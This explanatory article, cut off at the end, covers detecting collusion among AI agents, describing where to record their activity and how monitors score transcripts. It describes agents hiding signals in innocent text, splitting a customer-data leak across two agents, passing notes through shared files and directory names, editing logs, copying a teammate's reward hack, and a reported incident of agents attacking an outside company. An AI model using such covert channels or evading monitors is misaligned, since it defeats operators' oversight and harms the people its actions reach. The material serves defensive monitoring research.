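# Monitoring coordination between AI agents from inside a multi-agent system

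## Agents that work together, and what counts as collusion

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with instructions, a memory and tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. A multi-agent system is a group of such agents that work in one environment and can affect each other through messages, shared files or shared tools. Operators build these groups to split up large jobs or to have one agent check another's work. Using a group adds the risk that some of the agents will coordinate on something the operator never asked for. Monitoring for this means recording what the agents write, do and pass to each other, and searching the records for signs of collusion. The monitor can be a program, another model or a person.

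*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, breaks an agent's loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts through one of its tools and observes the outcome, then repeats the cycle. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. Words like "plan" and "collude" describe how this output looks from outside, and Reid and colleagues warn that they don't imply intent or human-like understanding.

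### One task in a four-agent system

One example is a software team of four agents: a coordinator, two coders (A and B) and a reviewer. They share a file store and can all message one another. Their operator runs a billing program that rounds the tax on refunds the wrong way, and asks them to fix it.

1. The operator's request goes into a model call, which is one request to a language model with its prompt, its output and, where available, its reasoning. The coordinator's output is a plan and two messages. Coder A is to repair the rounding, and coder B is to write tests that the repair must pass.
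2. Coder A's first output is a tool call, a request for an action outside the model. Here it asks the harness to open `export.py`. The harness does so and puts the file's text into A's next prompt. Several model calls later, A saves a new version to the file store.
3. Coder B reads the new version, writes eleven tests and runs them. One fails. B messages A directly, without going through the coordinator, and A changes two lines.
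4. The reviewer reads both files, runs the tests again and sends the coordinator an approval.
5. The coordinator tells the operator that the repair is done.

The operator sees only the first and last messages. Between them, the agents make perhaps thirty model calls and a dozen or more tool calls, and exchange half a dozen messages, for a repair that a person would describe in one line.

Commercial products already work this way. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding tool, describes a team lead, teammates, a shared task list and a mailbox for each agent. Each mailbox is a file on disk. Every teammate works in its own context window (the text its model can take in at once), and teammates can message each other without going through the lead.

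### Who has to gain, and who has to lose

Collusion ordinarily means secret cooperation between two or more parties to someone else's disadvantage, and the standard example is price fixing by firms. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, gives reasons why this definition does not fully fit software. One is that it is hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm. Another is that colluding agents may have compatible interests from the start, unlike rivals who agree to stop competing, and these interests may conflict with those of the people the agents work for.

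In 2023 Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a general formal definition for learning agents, programs that adjust their behaviour to earn higher payoffs. Their setting is a partially observable stochastic game. At each step all agents act, their actions and chance together change the state of the world, and each agent sees only part of that state and receives a payoff. A policy is a rule that picks an agent's action from what it has seen so far. Write $\pi$ for a joint policy, one rule per agent, and $U^i(\pi)$ for the payoff agent $i$ can expect under it. The definition, which Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, restate, takes a group $C$ of at least two colluders and a separate group $V$ of at least one victim. A joint policy $\pi'$ is weakly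 collusive relative to $\pi$ when

$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi) \text{ for every } j \in C, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi) \text{ for every } i \in V.$$

It is strongly collusive if $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

The definition deliberately omits both intent and secrecy. Secrecy is left out because the victims lose just as much when the colluders act in the open. The definition relies on a comparison with a baseline $\pi$, so the result depends heavily on which baseline is chosen. Suppose the coders and the reviewer all skip the tests and finish sooner. They gain relative to a baseline in which everyone runs the tests. But they gain nothing relative to one in which everyone always skipped them, so under that baseline their behavior doesn't count as collusion.

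Rose and colleagues object, more basically, that nobody has shown that a language model has consistent payoffs to compare. The victims can also be outsiders who aren't players in the game. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents opened unapproved channels to each other and attacked the company Hugging Face, no agent ended up worse off. One could add the operator or the outside company as a player, but someone would then have to put numbers on that player's losses. Rose and colleagues define collusion without payoffs. Under their definition, two or more agents collude if they have communicated, directly or indirectly, and then take actions that an outside party such as the operator classes as harmful. Ideally, the communication would also have to cause the actions. Checking that means rerunning the system without the message, which an observer often cannot do, so Rose and colleagues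 require only correlation.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the designer intended, at the expense of the system's objectives. The collusion is secret when agents coordinate through hidden channels that look innocuous. They do this with steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. The sender and receiver must share a set of possible messages, a way to encode them and a way to decode them. This shared scheme can be very simple. For example, coder A could end a handover note with "Thanks!" to tell the reviewer to approve the code without scrutiny, and with a full stop otherwise.

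The same paper explains why agents might collude secretly. Let an agent's objective be $J = g + h$, where $g$ measures success at its main goal and $h$ measures how well it keeps to the attached conditions, penalties included. Suppose honest work gives $g = 10$ and collusion of either kind gives $g = 13$, while $h$ is zero except for a penalty of 5 on collusion that the overseer can see. Honest work then totals 10, open collusion 8 and secret collusion 13. Motwani and colleagues rank honest work above open collusion in general, but this holds only if the penalty is larger than the gain from colluding (with a penalty of 2, open collusion would total 11). Secret collusion scores highest in both cases. An agent optimising this badly specified objective would therefore favour secret collusion even if it had no wish to deceive. Without the penalty, hiding would bring no advantage over colluding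 openly, so an overseer who punishes only visible collusion creates the incentive to hide it.

Both definitions require at least two agents and something they jointly gain or pursue. Foxabbott and colleagues also require that another player in the game loses, while Motwani and colleagues require that the designer does. In a system with a single operator, the two fit into one working definition, in which collusion is coordination by some of the agents toward a goal that conflicts with the task their operator set. Secret collusion is collusion that the agents hide from whoever oversees them. In mid-2026, thousands of agents used a small German wiki as a message board to relay task answers. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) reports the investigators' definition, which is similar. They counted the case as collusion because the agents cooperated for an advantage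 "in a way their developers did not intend".

The working definition does not cover harmful coordination that an operator orders. If an operator orders its agents to fix prices, agents that obey act against society's interest but not against their task. The operator also has no reason to make its monitor flag them.

Most research on collusion has looked at markets, where the parties are supposed to compete. The billing team is different because all four agents are supposed to cooperate. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of team and notes that the team's motives become mixed once some agents have a hidden objective.

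### Four things that look like collusion in the records

Sanctioned teamwork is the hardest behavior to distinguish from collusion because both involve coordination. Coders A and B may exchange forty messages in ten minutes, leave the coordinator out, and then save two changes that fit together perfectly. Colluding agents would produce the same pattern of messages and changes. The difference is their goal, so a monitor has to know what the operator asked for before it can judge their behavior. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* lists distinguishing collusion from legitimate cooperation as one of its research priorities.

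Copies of one model also make identical mistakes. Suppose both coders and the reviewer run on the same model. Coder A writes date code that wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year, coder B writes a test that expects the same wrong date, and the reviewer approves both. This looks like a cover-up, though no agent mentioned leap years to another. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random picks. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models.

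*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that copies of a single model, tested on the cooperative card game Hanabi, failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This is partly because all copies tend to fail on hard questions. Adjusting for difficulty and accuracy removed the excess for two smaller models, Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini, but copies of Opus 5.5 still made joint errors 1.66 times as often as expected. A collusion test that assumes honest agents err independently will therefore wrongly flag honest agents, and with some models it will do so often.

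Tacit collusion is a collusive outcome that the parties reach without any explicit agreement. For example, an operator might score the coders on approvals and the reviewer on speed, and let all of them keep notes from earlier tasks. From their notes, the coders learn to favour small submissions, which pass quickly, and the reviewer learns to only glance at these, since nobody complains. Both scores rise and the code gets worse, though no agent proposes any of this in a message. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts how pricing programs that learn separately from their own profits can end up with high prices in a similar way. Antitrust law, however, generally requires an agreement. Judged by payoffs, the coders and the reviewer are colluding against the operator. Their case still belongs among the look-alikes because the messages contain no plot, and the evidence is in the agents' choices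 and the results.

Finally, bad habits can spread by imitation. Coder A gets past a faulty test by writing the expected answer straight into the code, and the file store marks the work as accepted. The next day, coder B opens that file and does the same. In experiments reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents similarly copied a teammate's cheat from a shared record. Both coders now break the same rule in the same way, but they aren't working together. The operator would do better to deal with the file than to look for collusion.

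An operator would probably want to hear about all of these except the teamwork. The broader term "anomalous joint behaviour" covers them. It means group behaviour that departs from the system's normal pattern, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Acceptable messages, abnormal group

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report from the same Australian institute, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Messages that are each safe can also be unsafe together, as a simple calculation shows.

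Suppose that over 400 tasks, coder A marks a test as "skip for now" in 40, and the reviewer approves without running the tests in 40. Either event has plenty of innocent explanations, so a monitor that reads one message at a time would let all 80 pass. If the two events were unrelated, they should coincide in about $400 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 4$ tasks. If they coincide in 36 instead, each message still looks ordinary, and the reviewer still runs the tests as often overall as it would with an honest coder. Only the frequency with which the two events coincide is abnormal, and a monitor can't see that in any single message.

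It still might not be collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. If the test server was down during those 36 tasks, coder A had a reason to skip the tests and the reviewer had nothing to run.

Agents can also divide a harmful act into harmless parts. Coder A adds a debugging function that copies customer records to a temporary folder. Coder B adds a nightly backup that uploads the temporary folder to an outside address. A reviewer who sees one change at a time could reasonably approve each, but together they leak the customer list. In the "Thanks!" code, the sender chose the message because it would look acceptable.

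### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Suppose a monitor gives each of 1,000 runs of the billing team a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose too that someone knows which 20 of the runs involved collusion.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No collusion | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Because collusion is rare in this example, only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, and whoever investigates them will find no collusion about three times out of four. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but usually lowers recall too.

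AUROC evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one collusive run and one innocent run in which the collusive run has the higher score. With 20 collusive runs and 980 innocent ones, there are $20 \times 980 = 19{,}600$ pairs. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every collusive run at the false-alarm rate an operator will accept. Suppose a monitor ranks 49 innocent runs above all 20 collusive ones and the other 931 innocent runs below them. Its AUROC is $931/980 = 0.95$. But if the operator tolerates false alarms on only 1% of innocent runs, about ten of them, the monitor catches no collusion, because the ten highest scores all belong to innocent runs. Recall at a stated false-alarm rate reveals this problem. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reports that a probe caught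 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the model while it processes text. On the billing team's 1,000 runs, that performance would mean flagging nine of the 20 collusive runs and about ten innocent ones.

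## What an inside observer can record that a network boundary cannot

A monitor can score only the activity that has been recorded. When coder B in the billing team messages coder A about a failed test, the message, files, test results and reviewer's approval all stay inside the operator's own system. To search this traffic, the operator has to decide where to put a recorder. The usual places, from the outside in, are the edge of the network, the gateway through which model calls pass, the agent framework, the operating system and the model itself. Recorders further in tend to capture more detail and need more access to install, but each one misses things that another would catch.

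### The edge of the network

The network boundary is the firewall or proxy that controls and logs traffic entering or leaving the system. A typical log entry records the time, the source, the destination, the number of bytes and whether a rule allowed the connection. Encryption hides the content unless the operator has set up the proxy to decrypt it. A network team can install a firewall or proxy without changing the agents, and most companies already have one. The log entries are small, and the boundary delays the agents' traffic no more than any other traffic.

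If the billing team uses a hosted model, its thirty or so model calls appear at the boundary as encrypted traffic to the provider's address. A colluding team would produce much the same log. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, the log may be empty whether or not the team is colluding. The boundary log becomes useful only after internal coordination has led to outside action, for instance when coder B's nightly backup sends the customer list to an unfamiliar address.

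A proxy that decrypts traffic can record somewhat more. Since its July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has required tool requests over HTTP to carry the operation and the tool's name in their headers. A proxy can therefore log which tool an agent used without reading the body of the request, and servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match. The operator can easily list the outside tools in use this way, but the list gives no information about messages that stay inside the system.

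### The model gateway

Many operators send all model calls through a gateway, their own server that relays requests to the model. The gateway handles the text unencrypted, so it can store every prompt and output. The outputs include the tool calls that a model requests, and the next prompt usually includes their results. Coder B's message reaches coder A's model as part of a prompt, so the gateway also captures most of the conversation between agents. To install a gateway, the operator changes the address where the agents' software sends its requests. Each agent should also get its own access key so that the log shows which agent made each call.

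The log doesn't record what happens between model calls. It shows that coder A's model requested to run a script and what the harness later sent back, but not what the script did.

Recording every prompt in full stores the same text many times, because the model keeps no memory between calls and the harness resends the whole conversation each time. If an agent makes 30 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) to the conversation, the prompts total $1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 30) = 465{,}000$ tokens, of which only 30,000 are new text. An operator can avoid most of this repetition by storing each message once.

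A monitor can copy a call into a log without delaying it, but a check that must finish before the call goes ahead holds up the run, and the resulting delay may be longer than the check itself. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) inserted a single one-second delay into runs of two systems, using 30 programming tasks and five runs per task. Delaying one message between agents in a simple two-agent workflow lengthened the run by 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a larger team of software agents, the same delay added 59 seconds on average (median 6.6), and delaying one model call instead added 48 seconds (median 13.9). A few very long runs account for much of these averages, and some of that may be ordinary variation, since ChatDev's agents don't take the same number of turns each time.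 Even the medians are well above one second, which is a reason to inspect copies afterwards and reserve blocking checks for steps that are worth the wait.

### Tracing inside the agent framework

Instrumentation is code inside a program that records events of interest. In an agent framework, these records are usually traces and spans. A trace is the linked record of one run, and a span is one timed step in that run, such as a model call or a tool call.

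*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) creates spans by replacing each public method of an agent (each function that other code can call) with a wrapper. When the method is called, the wrapper creates a span identifier and attaches the identifier of the current trace. It writes a start record with the method's name and a summary of the arguments, notes the time and runs the original method. When the method returns a result, the wrapper checks it for a marked-off stretch of reasoning and stores any it finds as a separate record. It then logs the duration and a summary of the result, and passes the result on. If the method fails, the wrapper logs the error and passes that on too, so the agent behaves as it would without the wrapper. AgentTrace also records the agent's interactions with databases, websites and files.

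Monitoring software can compare spans from different frameworks only if the frameworks use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, supplies such names. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for the agent's name and identifier, the conversation, the model and the numbers of input and output tokens. A tool call gets its own span, with the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The conventions still have the status "Development", so the names may change.

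By default, these spans leave out what the agents wrote. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advise against capturing instructions, messages and outputs unless the user opts in, because the text is often large and sensitive. A default trace therefore records the "Thanks!" that tells the reviewer to approve bad code as a model call with a token count and no text. An operator looking for collusion has to turn content capture on. The conventions let the operator either put the text in the spans or keep it in separate storage with its own access rules and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data.

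A span covers one step by one agent, so connecting coder A's steps to coder B's requires an identifier that travels with the message. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes the usual method, a short header with four fields: a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the sender's span and some flags. When B sends A a message, B's instrumentation writes this header into the message's metadata. A's instrumentation reads the header and opens a new span with the same trace identifier and B's span as the parent. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool records a send span and a receive span for every message, each with the sender, the recipient, a message identifier, a short preview and a hash (a fingerprint that changes if the text does). For tool calls, the Model Context Protocol specifies where in the request the identifiers go, so that tools from different makers look for them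 in the same place.

The last step is to put the log back together. Here are seven spans from the billing team's trace:

| Span | Parent | Agent | Step | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Coordinator | Handles the operator's request | 10:00:00 |
| 2 | 1 | Coder B | Works on the tests | 10:02:10 |
| 3 | 2 | Coder B | Tool call: runs the tests, one fails | 10:04:05 |
| 4 | 2 | Coder B | Sends a message to coder A | 10:04:21 |
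| 5 | 4 | Coder A | Receives the message | 10:04:22 |
| 6 | 5 | Coder A | Model call | 10:04:23 |
| 7 | 5 | Coder A | Tool call: saves `export.py` | 10:04:40 |

The software collects every span with the same trace identifier, starts from the one without a parent, places each remaining span under its parent and sorts by start time. The chain of parents from span 7 runs through span 5 to span 4, so the log links A's edit to B's message even if the two agents ran on different machines. Timestamps alone would not link them reliably, because another message could have reached A at 10:04:20, and clocks on different machines disagree. The link shows that A was handling B's message when it saved the file, but not whether A would have made the same edit without the message.

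The developers of the agent system are the people who can install this, usually with a few lines of code. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but give no measurement. Storage depends mostly on whether the spans include text. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded tens to a few hundred spans per run across five multi-agent applications. One span took up 13,802 characters, of which about 12,000 were the agent's output. A structured summary reduced it to one line of 245 characters. A hundred spans of the original length would take about 1.4 megabytes for one run, or about 1.4 terabytes for a million runs.

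The wrappers record only what passes through them. If coder A runs a shell command that starts three other programs, the span contains the command and its output but has no entry for those programs or the files they changed.

### Sensors in the operating system

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A sensor that logs these requests works with any agent framework and also covers whatever a shell command sets off. But the log entries alone are hard to interpret. If one records that process 4121 wrote to `build.sh`, a coding agent could have been doing its job or sabotaging the build, and the entry doesn't identify the prompt that led to the write.

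*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) supplies that context by matching model calls to operating-system events. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator run small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. It hooks into the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic to copy each prompt before encryption and each response after decryption. It also logs new processes, opened files and network connections. Suppose coder A's model responds with a request to run `build.sh`, and 200 milliseconds later a shell opens that file. AgentSight checks whether A's process started the shell, whether the event came soon enough after the response (the window is 100 to 500 milliseconds) and whether the file name in the response matches the one in the event. Another language model then assesses the joined record.

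In one test of AgentSight, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send the machine's password file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which ran from the page visit to the upload. In another test, it monitored six agents developing software together. The merged record showed some of them getting stuck and retrying because others had locked the files they needed. A log of messages would not contain this interaction because the agents affected each other without sending a message.

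Zheng and colleagues measured how much the tool slowed three coding tasks, with three runs each, and found slowdowns of 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%. The tool's main weakness is that it relies on timing and on parent-child relationships between processes. If coder A schedules a script to run an hour later, the system's scheduler starts it, so the script runs far outside the time window and doesn't descend from A's processes.

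*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by attaching the link to the file. When its sensor detects a new prompt, it gives the process a numbered label. The label passes to any file the process writes, and then to any process that opens the file, no matter how much later. In a test, an agent in one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. A separate session later opened the file and ran the command, and the labels connected it to the session that had written the instruction. AgentLoupe slowed three coding tasks by 4.5%, 8.0% and 7.7%, against 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% for AgentSight on the same tasks, so the extra link adds up to 6 percentage points. The evidence that this works is two case studies, and Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often the labels spread too far or get lost.

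An operator who cannot put programs into the kernel can instead poll, taking a snapshot of the running processes at fixed intervals. Polling works on more operating systems but records less. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) started short-lived processes and counted how many their polling sensor caught. It caught 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds when it took a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, and none when it took one every half second. The sensor also made three test workloads take between 62% and 409% longer and left between 1 and 12 megabytes of records per run. These slowdowns aren't comparable with AgentSight's, because Wong and Chen's workloads only handled files and started processes. A coding agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so a sensor adds a smaller percentage to its total running time.

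Whoever administers the machine can install such sensors without changing the agents, but the sensors cover only that machine. They record nothing on the computers of a hosted model's provider or a remote tool.

### The model's activations

Activations are available only to whoever runs the model, either the provider of a hosted model or an operator who has downloaded the weights. Recording them requires changes to the inference software. Activations can contain information that the agent never writes down, which a probe may be able to read, but they don't show what happened to a file or a process afterwards.

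Storing a model's activations in full is rarely practical. A model with 80 layers that produces 8,192 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number, generates $80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 1.3$ million bytes per token, or about 13 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Storing a single layer for the same conversation would take 164 megabytes. An operator who runs a probe during the model call and keeps only its score needs a few bytes per token, but can't later apply a better probe to old conversations.

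### Two agents and a shared folder

Suppose coder A and the reviewer run in separate containers (walled-off environments) on one server. Both can use an internal file service that appears to them as an ordinary folder, and the operator has approved it for build files. At 14:02 coder A saves a file there named `build-notes.txt`, with the text "Skip the refund tests on my changes and I'll keep them small." The reviewer opens it at 16:30 and from then on approves A's changes without running those tests, although the two never exchange a message.

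| Observation point | 14:02: coder A saves the note | 16:30: the reviewer opens it | What connects the two events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Network boundary, if the service sits beyond the proxy | A permitted upload to an approved address | A permitted download from the same address | An address that every agent uses |
| Model gateway | A's output, with the request to save the file and the note's text | The reviewer's next prompt, with the note's text | The same sentence in two calls |
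| Framework instrumentation | A tool-call span, with the text if the operator turned content on | Another tool-call span | The file name, in two separate traces |
| Operating-system sensor | A's process writes to the file | The reviewer's process opens the file | The file, or a label attached to it |
| Activations | Numbers from the model as it writes the note | Numbers from the model as it reads the note | Nothing, without the other records |

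The boundary log is empty because the note never leaves the server. Moving the file service to the far side of the proxy helps very little, because both requests are of a kind the operator allowed. Blocking them would also stop the agents from sharing build files.

The framework's two spans end up in separate traces because the file service stores the file but discards the identifier that came with the request. When the reviewer opens the note, there is no header to take a parent from. This also happens in ordinary software. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Context Propagation* lists passing work through a queue as a common cause of broken traces. OpenTelemetry advises finding another place to hold the identifier in such cases. Here, the file service could save the writer's identifier with the file and return it to whoever opens the file. AgentLoupe's labels would make the same link without any change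 to the service, if both agents run on the machine where the sensor keeps its labels.

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let its models install software from a package service that it hosted internally. OpenAI says it meant most of its agents to stay isolated from one another, but Fortune (2026) reports that agents saved files of notes for one another in a repository and used these files as a message board. In a network log, a request to that service would have looked like an agent fetching software.

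### What stays out of view

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* reports that after OpenAI rebuilt the package service, agents found another channel by encoding messages in directory names. A recorder that stored only the contents of files would have missed these messages. Agents can use anything that one can change and another can inspect as a channel, including a file's date or the order of items in a list, so an operator can't expect to instrument every channel in advance. An operating-system sensor works better here than the other recorders because creating a directory goes through the kernel whether or not anyone thought of it as communication, but someone still has to work out that the directory's name is a message.

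Logs can also be scattered across agents. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, describe an IBM system in which each of five agents writes its own log. The agents don't yet pass trace identifiers to each other, so following one request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached. Missing names also make it harder to tell which agents worked together. Honeycomb's monitoring software, for example, displays a span without an agent's name under "Unknown".

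With a closed model, the operator can't see the activations and often can't see the full chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts). AgentTrace can store reasoning only if the provider's response includes it. A colluding agent could therefore plan in text that only the provider holds, and the operator's log would include the finished message but not the planning behind it.

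Agents run by different organisations are harder still to monitor. Suppose coder A asks another company's agent for the current tax rates. A joint trace is technically possible, since the tool call can carry the identifiers into the other company's server and on to whatever that server uses. But OpenTelemetry advises caution because incoming identifiers may be forged and outgoing ones may reveal how the internal system works, so a careful company may drop both. Each company then holds only its own part of the record. The billing team's operator can establish that A made the call and what came back, but cannot check what else the other agent was doing or for whom. If the two agents were colluding, the evidence might emerge only by combining two logs that neither company wants to share.

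A log complete enough to reveal a hidden agreement is also a privacy risk, because it gathers in one place the custom data, source code and any passwords that the agents handled. Wong and Chen's software keeps its records on the local machine for this reason, although they note that local storage does not make the data harmless. Separate storage with strict access rules reduces the risk. Deleting the text early reduces it further, but the evidence is then lost if suspicion arises a month later.

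### Records the agents can write to

AgentTrace writes its log from inside the program that runs the agent, and its software only appends to the log files. However, an agent that can run shell commands under the same user account could open a file and delete a line unless the operating system prevents it. ExecWeave adds a list of fingerprints of its files so that later changes can be detected. Wong and Chen point out that this offers no protection against an adversary if the list is stored in the same writable place as the evidence, because the adversary can change both.

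Sending each record, as soon as it exists, to a machine that the agents cannot log in to, through a connection that accepts only new entries, prevents them from changing or removing existing records. An agent might still avoid creating a record or create a false one.

Comparing logs from different layers helps detect false and missing records. If the reviewer's framework log contains a test run but the operating system started no test program, the log entry is false. If the gateway relayed 31 model calls and the framework recorded 30, one call bypassed the instrumentation. If a message's hash on arrival differs from its hash at sending, something changed the message in transit. To hide a step completely, an agent would have to falsify several logs in different places and keep them consistent, and it would need administrator rights to change some of them.

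This works only to the extent that the layers are independent. If the gateway and the framework both record the command in a model's output, their agreement is not evidence that the command ran. Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries that AgentSight monitors "tamper-proof", which is true only as long as the agent can't gain control of the machine. An operator should not assume that it can't, because the OpenAI agents exploited weaknesses in their environment to reach the internet.

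Matching records across layers can also introduce errors. When ExecWeave looks for the process behind a command, it makes no link if several processes fit. But if the sensor missed the real process and only one other process fits, ExecWeave can link the command to the wrong one. In a system with many agents, an investigator could then blame agent A for something agent B did. Wong and Chen mark every such link as inferred, and an investigator should check it against the original records before accusing an agent of collusion.

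## Reading messages, prompts and reasoning with another model

A full log of one billing task runs to about 30,000 tokens, and the operator's staff can't read thousands of these. They can instead give the text to another language model and ask it to look for problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning. The method needs no access to activations and works on any record that contains text.

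### From a transcript to a score

A text monitor is a language model with its own prompt. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage by agents, includes a complete example. The monitor receives the user's task, followed by the agent's messages and its tool calls with their arguments and results. It must decide whether the agent went beyond the user's request or acted against their wishes, and then give a suspicion score from 0 to 100. For the billing team, an operator would supply the records of all four agents and ask whether any are coordinating toward a goal that conflicts with the repair.

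Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe such a monitor by which part of the record it reads, when it gives a score, and how it arrives at that score. In most of their tests, the model writes a few sentences of reasoning and then a number from 1 to 10. They average five answers because the same model can answer differently each time. If coder A's latest edit gets 6, 8, 7, 7 and 7, its score is 7. The main monitor that Raghav (2026) tests in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* gets a fixed yes-or-no question and returns the probability of "yes" without writing any text.

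To set the threshold, the operator scores innocent runs with the monitor and picks the lowest score that keeps the false-alarm rate acceptable. Sometimes no score does this. One design that Pramod and colleagues tried gave about a quarter of innocent runs the top score, so even flagging only that score produced a false-alarm rate of about 25%.

The wording of the question put to a monitor can matter more than the choice of model. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The agent obeyed the instruction in the harmful runs and refused it in the innocent ones. A monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation had an AUROC of 0.52, close to guessing, because the malicious text was there either way. The same model reached 0.985 when asked about the agent's current action. A collusion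 monitor faces this problem whenever coder A proposes skipping the tests and the reviewer declines, since only A has done anything wrong. Asking about actions doesn't fully solve the problem, because in another test, where agents refused harmful requests from their users, monitors with the action question still flagged 28–48% of the refusals on most models.

Labelled examples can help a lot. In Raghav's experiments, one agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, and the monitor had to predict before each reply whether the reply would contain the secret. The yes-or-no monitor, which had no training on such cases, caught 26% of the leaks at a false-alarm rate of roughly 5%. Its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.96 for a simple classifier that Raghav trained on the words in labelled calls. But the training and test cases came from the same six scenarios, and few operators have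 labelled examples of collusion to train on.

### One message, one agent or the whole group

A monitor with the narrowest scope reads one message at a time, which takes little compute and is enough when the message is harmful by itself. Pramod and colleagues tested this scope on decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and gives them to an agent one by one. At a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, a monitor that read only the current message caught 78% of the attacks. When it was given the agent's whole history and much the same question, it caught 94%. One model wrote all of these conversations and simulated the tools, so the gap could be larger or smaller in real logs.

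Giving a monitor more history doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a covert task over several code changes. Monitors that were just given more history missed it, and only a monitor that tracked suspicious signs as they built up caught it.

Reading one agent's history is also not enough if another agent does part of the work. In the customer-records leak, coder A copies the records to a temporary folder and coder B uploads that folder. The table shows how a monitor might score this leak, using invented scores from 1 to 10 and an alarm at 7.

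| Time | Record | Message alone | That agent's history | Merged history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:02 | A's tool call adds a debugging function to `export.py` that copies customer records to `/tmp/debug` | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11:05 | A to coordinator: "Added a debug function to trace the rounding error" | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 11:31 | B's tool call schedules a nightly upload of `/tmp` to an outside server | 4 | 4 | 9 |
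| 11:33 | B to coordinator: "Nightly backup of test results is on" | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Only the merged history contains both the customer records from A's history and the upload from B's, with the shared folder connecting them. A monitor that reads each agent separately has the same limitation as one that reads a single agent's messages one at a time. *Multi-Agent AI Control*, an AISI study by Makins, Angelini and colleagues (2026), found that monitoring each agent separately becomes less likely to catch any of the attackers as more agents share an act.

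The operator builds the merged history by sorting all the agents' records by time. Every internal message then appears twice, once as sent and once as received, and the monitor needs only one copy. When a coordinating agent hands out the parts of an attack, Pramod and colleagues suggest reading that agent's record alone, because it contains all the parts. That shortcut doesn't work here because the coders divided the work themselves, and the coordinator's record contains two harmless status reports.

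The merged history shows that customer data will leave the company, but not whether A and B planned this or made two careless changes on the same morning. Evidence of a plan has to come from something they wrote or read.

### What each kind of text adds

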